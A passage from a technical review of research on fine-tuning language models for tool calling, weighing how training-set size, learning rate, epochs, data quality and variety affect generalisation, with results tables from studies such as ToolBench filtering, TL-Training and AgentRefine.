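Deng and Mihalcea blame the learning rate, which was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for all three models. The comparison is weak evidence about training-set size because the models were also fine-tuned from different base models, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Really Matters for Table LLMs?* that the choice of base model matters more than the training data.

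In their own sweeps, which are more informative, they trained several models for three epochs on 30 to 1,500 examples from three table datasets, and separately varied the learning rate with 1,500 examples. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, on IFEval and TabFact. In TabFact, one of the three datasets, a model decides whether a statement agrees with a table.

| Model | TabFact, 30 to 1,500 examples | IFEval, 30 to 1,500 examples | TabFact, ten times the learning rate | IFEval, ten times the learning rate |
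|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +22.1 | +2.8 | 0.0 | −7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +64.2 | −3.7 | −1.2 | −34.2 |
| Mistral 7B | +70.1 | −2.0 | −16.7 | −24.7 |
| Phi 3 7B | +64.2 | +7.4 | −22.9 | −39.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA | +9.9 | −3.5 | +0.1 | −16.3 |

More examples helped on the table task and had little effect on instruction-following, while a higher learning rate did a lot of damage. The IFEval columns are only roughly comparable, because scores in the two experiments differ by about nine points for most of the settings they share.

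Much of the early gain on TabFact probably came from learning the answer format. Three of the models scored below 10% after 30 examples, although guessing would get about half the questions right. The gains then shrank, and going from 600 to 1,500 examples added at most about four points.

The number of examples may still matter for general ability. With batches of 16, the largest set took only about 280 updates. By the crude measure of updates times learning rate, raising the learning rate tenfold is equivalent to using ten times as many examples. Training on 15,000 examples at the low rate might therefore have done similar damage, but Deng and Mihalcea didn't try it.

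They used these results to train a model called TAMA, with 200 examples from each of 13 datasets, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and two epochs. On the first of two unfamiliar table benchmarks, accuracy rose from 53.6% for the base model to 64.9%. After a third epoch it fell to 52.6%, below the base model. At half the learning rate, accuracy stayed at 64% to 65% for all six epochs. The benchmark has 500 questions, so the 12-point drop is about four standard errors, though it comes from a single training run.

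These tests on unfamiliar tables varied the learning rate and the number of epochs but not the number of examples. They show that 2,600 examples can be enough for good results on new table tasks, but not whether more would have made the results worse.

### Reconciling the results

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. O'Neill and colleagues prefer fresh examples to repeated ones because of validation loss, while Kopiczko and colleagues prefer repeated ones because of accuracy on maths and science problems. Validation loss kept rising in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments too, even as accuracy improved. Their models also needed repetition to learn to finish long solutions. After one epoch of training, they finished only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs.

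Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that repeated passes and more examples can both help. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to maths problems, with 640 updates in every run, and tested it on science questions (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench) and IFEval.

| Training | Batch size | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
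| 20,000 examples, 1 epoch | 32 | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 examples, 8 epochs | 32 | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 examples, 8 epochs | 256 | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

Repeating a small set worked better than one pass over a large one. But with eight epochs on each, the larger set did better on all three tests, even though none of them is about maths. The larger set also used larger batches, so the model processed eight times as many examples in the same number of updates, and the last two rows don't isolate the effect of variety.

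Ren and colleagues also tracked scores during training. On several tests outside maths, scores first fell and later rose above their starting level. Answers became much longer during the fall and shorter again during the recovery. Zeng and colleagues' tool-using model similarly took more turns and then fewer as its training set grew. Someone who stopped during the dip in scores would conclude that training harms generalisation. Too much training can still do harm. With 16 epochs and a constant learning rate twice as high, scores fell on most tests, including maths.

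The studies also seem to disagree about learning rates, because Ren and colleagues found weaker transfer with a smaller one. They started from models without any instruction training, which had a lot of room to improve, while Deng and Mihalcea mostly started from models that already followed instructions well and had more ability to lose. The same difference may explain why Kopiczko and colleagues, who also used untuned base models, saw no extra forgetting from many epochs, while O'Neill and colleagues saw instruction-following decline.

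The effect of adding data also depends on whether the examples teach facts or a procedure. Learning where one person was born doesn't help a model learn where another was born, but each worked solution gives it more practice in the same kind of reasoning. When the examples teach a procedure, adding new ones usually brings diminishing gains rather than a drop in performance. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), for instance, a model learning to extract information got most of its improvement from the first quarter of the data and modest gains from the rest.

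### What carries over to tool calling

The factual-question experiments share several features with the first stage of TP-LLaMA's training, including Llama 2 models and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. But the peak at 240 examples can't be used to infer the right number of trajectories. Training on even the smaller TP-LLaMA set took about 1,390 SFT updates, almost six times as many as the run on 1,920 facts.

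The harm from unfamiliar facts could still occur in tool use. Most tool calls require the model to read the prompt, which describes the tools, rather than recall facts. But ChatGPT wrote ToolBench's calls and may have filled in some arguments from memory, such as an airport code or a company's stock symbol. A smaller model that doesn't know the code would learn to make one up, and a larger training set would give it more practice at this. Researchers could check this by measuring how often the model produces the recorded arguments before fine-tuning, much as Ye and colleagues did with facts. If this were the cause, scores should also fall on in-distribution requests.

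The Baseten experiments used inputs closer in length to those in tool use, averaging roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. They are evidence against fresh examples being harmful in themselves, at least when the data are clean and the test resembles the training set. ToolBench's filter was much weaker, since it only required ChatGPT to reach a final answer. Baseten's judge also scored only the last reply in each conversation, so the scores don't show whether a model gets worse at recovering from a failed call partway through.

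The table experiments suggest that the best training-set size may depend on the learning rate. Deng and Mihalcea recommend at most $10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on table tasks, a tenth of the rate in TP-LLaMA's SFT stage. At the higher rate, the model lost 7.9 points on IFEval but none on TabFact, so a test on familiar tasks would not have shown the damage. Chen and colleagues report only one learning rate for each stage, and their larger training sets might have done better with a lower one.

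## Data quality, data variety and tests on unfamiliar tools

A larger training set often differs from a smaller one in content as well as size. If it has more faulty calls or a narrower range of requests, it can produce a worse model, even though adding more examples like those in the smaller set would help. Several experiments measure the effect of content by changing the examples while keeping their number fixed.

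### Faulty examples in ToolBench

Early tool-use datasets went into training with little checking. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for faults in ToolBench and in ToolAlpaca, a smaller dataset whose instructions need at most two calls. They judged each example by six criteria, three for the instruction and three for the recorded calls.

They labelled 50 training examples from each dataset by hand and then had ChatGPT check the rest. When asked just whether an instruction was specific enough, ChatGPT agreed with the human labels only 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 74% when it had to extract every value the tool calls would need and mark the missing ones.

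| Fault | What goes wrong | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | The user asks about "a famous actor" without naming one | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Incoherent instruction | The requests have little to do with each other | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Unsolvable instruction | The user wants a new email address, but the tools can only list domains and fetch messages | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Wrong parameters | The call looks up San Francisco, although the user named no place | 47.9% | 33.1% |
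| Missing calls | The calls cover only part of the request | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Unnecessary calls | Fewer calls would have been enough | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| At least one fault | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

On the hand-labelled ToolBench examples, ChatGPT's checks flagged 95% of the faulty ones, and 89% of the examples they flagged were faulty. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, about 79% of ToolBench examples are faulty, as are about a quarter of those that pass the checks. These estimates are based on only fifty examples, but the checks clearly remove most of the faults.

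Iskander and colleagues also tried a method that needs no definition of quality. They put each training example into the model's prompt as a demonstration and measured how well the model then handled seven test requests. Examples that helped more got a higher "in-context" score.

They used these measures to pick training sets of 10,000 examples each from ToolBench and 2,000 each from ToolAlpaca. They then used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-7B on the ToolBench sets and Vicuna-7B on the ToolAlpaca sets.

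| Training set | ToolBench pass rate | ToolAlpaca pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 48% |
| Lowest in-context scores | 24% | 48% |
| Highest in-context scores | 43% | 54% |
| Sound instructions | 49% | 52% |
| Sound instructions and calls | 52% | 54% |
| Sound instructions and calls, high in-context scores | 54% | 55% |
| Full original set (73,000 and 4,200 examples) | 45% | 56% |

Fine-tuning on the best 10,000 ToolBench examples gave a pass rate 19 points higher than fine-tuning on a random 10,000. The pass rate was also nine points higher (about 2.6 standard errors) than with the full set, using about 14% as many examples. The ToolAlpaca test has only 100 tasks, and the differences on it could all be due to chance.

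The larger of the two unfiltered ToolBench sets did better, which counts against concluding that smaller sets are better. Training on 73,000 examples gave 45%, and training on a random 10,000 gave 35%. The 45% seems to come from the published ToolLLaMA model, so the training settings may have differed. Iskander and colleagues also trained on 1,000 to 20,000 examples chosen by their different selection methods, and pass rates rose with size before levelling off.

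Evidence from TP-LLaMA's own dataset suggests that more examples of similar quality help, at least with SFT alone. But the test mixes ToolBench's scenarios, so the average could hide a drop on tasks that combine tools from several categories.

The results also suggest that faulty calls did less damage than faulty instructions. Selecting examples with sound instructions raised the pass rate by 14 points, even though about 70% of those examples still had faulty calls, close to the 74% in the whole dataset. Requiring sound calls as well added only three points, which could be due to chance.

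Part of the gain may come from a closer match between the training data and the test. Iskander and colleagues had cleaned the test with the same three instruction criteria, rewriting or discarding faulty requests until 420 sound ones remained. Selecting training data for sound instructions therefore also made it more like the test. A set selected only for sound calls would have helped to separate the effect of data quality from the effect of this match, but they didn't include one.

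### Training around mistakes

Researchers can keep a flawed trajectory instead of discarding it, and leave the mistakes out of the loss. The failed call and the correction that follows both stay in the training data, but training doesn't make the failed call more probable.

In *TL-Training*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) found tool-call errors in 17% of 12,247 trajectories that GPT-4 had produced for an earlier tool-using model. They then fine-tuned CodeLLaMA-2-7B on 1,217 trajectories of their own, once in the usual way and once with failed calls excluded from the loss. Excluding them raised the share of multi-turn tasks with a valid answer from 59.3% to 68.9% and lowered the error rate from 9.8% to 6.8%. With 382 test tasks, the gain in valid answers is almost three standard errors.

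Single-turn results were mixed. On one test the model chose the right tool and parameters for six fewer of the 114 tasks, while on another it improved by two or three points. TL-Training attributes this to such errors being rare in single-turn use.

*AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect on environments absent from training. The researchers had GPT-4o invent text-based worlds with their own places, objects and permitted actions. GPT-4o then acted as both game master and player, and the player made and corrected at least two mistakes in each game. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 8,000 transcripts of these games and tested it on other text games, including Alfworld, which has household tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away.

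| Training on 8,000 trajectories | Alfworld, tasks completed | SciWorld, average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes visible but not in the loss | 48.5% | 33.1% |
| Mistakes in the loss | 29.9% | 19.0% |
| New trajectories without mistakes or corrections | 49.3% | 21.3% |

The first two rows use the same trajectories, so neither the number of examples nor their variety can explain the difference, which is more than three standard errors on Alfworld's 134 tasks. On SciWorld, a set of science experiments, the model also did worse when its training data contained no mistakes. This is a reason to be careful with filters that discard every imperfect trajectory.

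ToolBench's solved paths can contain failed calls too. In the film-festival example, the successful attempt began with two calls to broken Vimeo functions, and ordinary SFT on such a trajectory trains the model to make those calls. A rule based on error messages might skip them, but it can't easily distinguish a badly written call from a sensible call to a service that is down.

### Variety at equal size

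Liang and colleagues compared training sets with different mixtures of sources. Their full collection has 390,060 examples, almost all from ten public datasets. One of these, Toucan, supplies about 83% of the public examples. The researchers added 2,937 generated examples to cover kinds of conversation that the public data mostly lack.

The table shows how often a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, given 20 candidate tools per task, picked exactly the right tools on tasks that need several calls. Errors in the arguments don't count against the model.

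| Training set | Examples | Right tools, several calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.7% |
| Generated data | 979 | 57.1% |
| Public data | 979 | 59.7% |
| Toucan only | 20,000 | 16.5% |
| Public data | 20,000 | 22.1% |
| Public and generated data | 20,000 | 22.4% |
| Public and generated data, without the test's tools | 20,000 | 22.4% |
| Full collection | 390,060 | 80.7% |

Liang and colleagues conclude from the runs with 20,000 examples that structural diversity matters more than scale. The public mixture beat Toucan alone by about six points. But the full collection scored almost 60 points higher than any set of 20,000, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The researchers warn, however, against comparing their 20,000-example results on these tasks with the full run.

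At face value, the score on public data falls from 59.7% to 22.1% as the training set grows from 979 to 20,000 examples. This drop is larger than TP-LLaMA's on a similar task. It disappears when the training set becomes another 20 times larger. If more fine-tuning data simply made models worse at combining tools, the model trained on the largest set should have scored lowest.

However, the drop may well be specific to one model. After fine-tuning on a version of the 20,000-example mixture with more balanced sources, Qwen3-8B scored 21.0%, while three smaller Qwen3 models scored about 50% and the 14-billion-parameter one scored 67.8%. Yet on tasks that need only one call, the 8B model scored 93.4%, compared with about 69% for the smaller ones. Perhaps it had learned to make one call and stop. Counting its calls per task would test this.

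To test whether the model had memorised tools, Liang and colleagues removed every tool in the test from the training examples. On tasks that need several calls, the score stayed at 22.4%, but this is weak evidence because the model did equally well before fine-tuning. On one-call tasks, which are more informative, the model scored 66.9% before fine-tuning, 89.8% after fine-tuning without the test's tools, and about 90% after fine-tuning with them. It had evidently learned something about choosing tools that carries over to new ones.

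However, three of the test's seven benchmarks come from the same projects as some of the public training datasets, so the model may already have been familiar with how their requests and descriptions are written.

### Transfer between three corpora

Laskar and colleagues tested transfer between sources more directly. They fine-tuned six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public corpora and on a mixture of them. The table shows the contents of each corpus and the models' scores on held-out xLAM tasks after SFT with LoRA, averaged over the six models.

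| | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 56,443 | 9,715 | 46,204 | about 49,700 |
| Near-duplicates removed beforehand | 3.5% | 0.9% | 58.5% | |
| Examples with no tool call | 0% | 56.1% | 73.3% | |
| Examples with several calls at once | 54.2% | 17.2% | 0% | |
| Average calls per example | 1.69 | 0.79 | 0.34 | |
| Score on xLAM | 87.8% | 75.3% | 64.8% | 82.5% |

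Before training on either dataset, the models averaged 73.7% on xLAM tasks. Training on 46,204 Glaive examples lowered that average, while training on 9,715 ToolACE examples raised it slightly.

Laskar and colleagues didn't vary the size of any corpus on its own, so their result doesn't establish that less data is better. A run on 9,715 randomly chosen Glaive examples would have shown whether the loss comes from the kind of example or from the amount of training on it. The example counts also overstate the difference in size, since Glaive has almost five times as many examples as ToolACE but only about twice as many tool calls, going by the averages in the table.

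Laskar and colleagues suggest that Glaive's narrow format, with mostly single calls, transfers badly. The scores fit this quite well. If questions in xLAM's test set need several calls as often as those in its training set, a model that only ever makes one call can score at most about 46%. After training on Glaive, the two smallest models scored 45.5% and 43.5%, close to that limit. They probably still got some of the multiple-call questions right, since otherwise they would have needed nearly perfect scores on the rest, but they may have failed most of them.

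The 4B model lost only 8.2 points and the 8B and 14B models about one point each, while the largest model improved slightly.

The mixture is almost the same size as Glaive, so the number of examples can't explain the 17.7-point difference between them. But 20,000 of the mixture's examples come from xLAM, so its score on xLAM isn't really a test of transfer. A mixture of only ToolACE and Glaive would have been a fairer comparison.

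When GRPO replaced SFT, the ranking of the two corpora reversed. Models trained on Glaive averaged 76.5% on xLAM, above the untrained models, while those trained on ToolACE averaged 62.6%. (The averages in this paragraph and the next are calculated from the published scores.) The drop with ToolACE was uneven across model sizes. The 4B model fell from 76.6% to 41.4% and the 32B model from 78.3% to 57.0%, but the 8B and 14B models improved a little. The reason is unclear. Glaive has even more examples without a tool call than ToolACE, which counts against the explanation that the models learned to avoid calling tools.

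Laskar and colleagues counted 54 settings in which the training and test data differ. GRPO did best in 29 of them and SFT in 19, and GRPO's average margin over SFT was under one point. But 18 of these settings use the mixture, which contains training data from all three test corpora. In the other 36 settings, GRPO's average margin was 1.4 points, and it beat SFT in 26. The gap in individual settings ranged from more than 25 points in SFT's favour to more than 25 points in GRPO's.

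They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, on the 4B model only.

| Corpus used for both training and test | Untrained | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6% | 88.0% | 80.4% |
| ToolACE | 28.1% | 30.4% | 22.8% |
| Glaive | 45.3% | 47.6% | 44.1% |

On two of the three corpora, full fine-tuning left the model scoring lower than it started, even though the test data came from the same corpus as the training data. Laskar and colleagues think this suggests that LoRA better preserves what the model learned in pretraining. They may be right, but they compared the methods only in-distribution and with one learning rate for each.

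### Renaming the available actions

A model can do well on a familiar task by following the instructions or by repeating memorised commands. Fu and colleagues tried to separate the two by rewording the actions in Alfworld without changing their meaning, and changing the game to accept the new wording. A model that follows the instructions should hardly be affected.

To test two earlier training collections, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, they trained LLaMA-3-8B on each. Both collections include Alfworld trajectories. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

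| Change to the instructions | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| "clean X with Y" becomes "clean X using Y" | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| No space between an object's name and its number | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

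The first change also covers the actions for heating and cooling. Replacing "with" by "using" was enough to cost Agent-FLAN 46 points.

Fu and colleagues report average drops of 25.6 points for AgentGym and about 30.3 for Agent-FLAN. Their averages include the original score and the score after retraining the models without data from the test environments. Over the four rewordings alone, the drops are 24.4 and 29.0 points, so including those two scores doesn't change the conclusion. Both models also scored well above the untrained model on average, so they hadn't only memorised phrases.

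AgentRefine's steady performance on the reworded Alfworld tasks is less impressive than it looks, because the model had never trained on Alfworld and so could not have memorised its phrases. Rewording one of the invented environments in its own training data would have been a fairer test.

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, repeat the earlier scores for all three trained agents, so their table isn't an independent replication. In a different approach, they left LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct unchanged, had it attempt each task five times, and trained a separate reward model to choose the best attempt. This completed between 48.5% and 54.5% of the Alfworld tasks under every wording. Fine-tuning the acting model on one task improved performance only on that task, whereas a reward model trained on one task mostly helped on others too.

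Only 672 of Agent-FLAN's 34,440 trajectories, or 2%, come from Alfworld. When Fu and colleagues retrained the model without those 672, it completed 1.5% of Alfworld tasks instead of 67.2%, so the other 33,768 trajectories had taught it almost nothing it could use there.

A larger training set didn't make memorisation worse in AgentRefine. With 4,000 trajectories, the model completed 36.6% of tasks in the original wording and an average of 29.7% in four new wordings. With 8,000, it completed 48.5% in both cases. Scores on the other games also rose as the set grew from 4,000 to 64,000 trajectories. GPT-4o invents new worlds as it generates trajectories, so a larger set is also more varied.

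Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to learning from corrections. But a model trained on 8,000 trajectories without mistakes or corrections handled the new wordings equally well, scoring 48.7%, so the variety of worlds is the more likely reason for the robustness. Fu and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint from ten epochs by its test results, so all of these scores are somewhat inflated.

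### Gains on unfamiliar real tools

Training on heavily checked data from real services has also improved performance on tools outside the training set. For *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) started with 49,937 APIs, tested them every week and kept the 3,571 that worked consistently. Two language models scored the 44,198 generated requests, and human annotators checked those that passed, leaving 17,540. The requests are in 29 languages and involve services from 40 countries.

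Zhang and Zhu split the data by API, so many of the APIs in the 1,750 test tasks are new to the model. They fine-tuned models with LoRA for three epochs on the other 15,790 tasks. The models improved on the dataset's own test, most of all on requests in languages other than English. They also chose and called tools more precisely on benchmarks from other research groups.

On a single GPU, that training would take about 5,900 updates, slightly more than the estimated 5,550 in TP-LLaMA's larger SFT stage. A run of this length on tool calls therefore doesn't necessarily damage performance on unfamiliar tools. LoRA and the careful filtering may have helped. Zhang and Zhu compare trained with untrained models, so we can't tell from their results whether 5,000 tasks would have worked better or worse than 15,790.

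### Could composition explain the TP-LLaMA drop?

Changing the content of a training set while keeping its size fixed or nearly fixed moved scores by 19 points in the ToolBench filtering experiment and by 66 points in the Agent-FLAN experiment. TP-LLaMA's drop was 25 points. A similar difference in scores between models trained on separate corpora, such as Glaive and ToolACE, is therefore no evidence about the effect of training set size.

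Differences in data quality or variety are a poor explanation for the TP-LLaMA drop, though, because both sets were apparently drawn at random from the same pool. In a random draw of 2,500 instructions, the share with faults and the share that combine tools from several categories each have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

Agent-FLAN's 672 trajectories show that a small group of examples can be decisive. The smaller TP-LLaMA set may have happened to include a few very useful ones, but that doesn't explain why the larger set did worse, because a sample four times as large should contain about four times as many.

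A longer run could still strengthen a harmful habit, such as avoiding multiple calls, which small models seem to have learned from Glaive. Of these experiments, only Iskander and colleagues' sweep varied both data quality and size. They found no such decline up to 20,000 examples, but they used SFT without a preference stage and gave no separate score for tasks that combine tools across categories.
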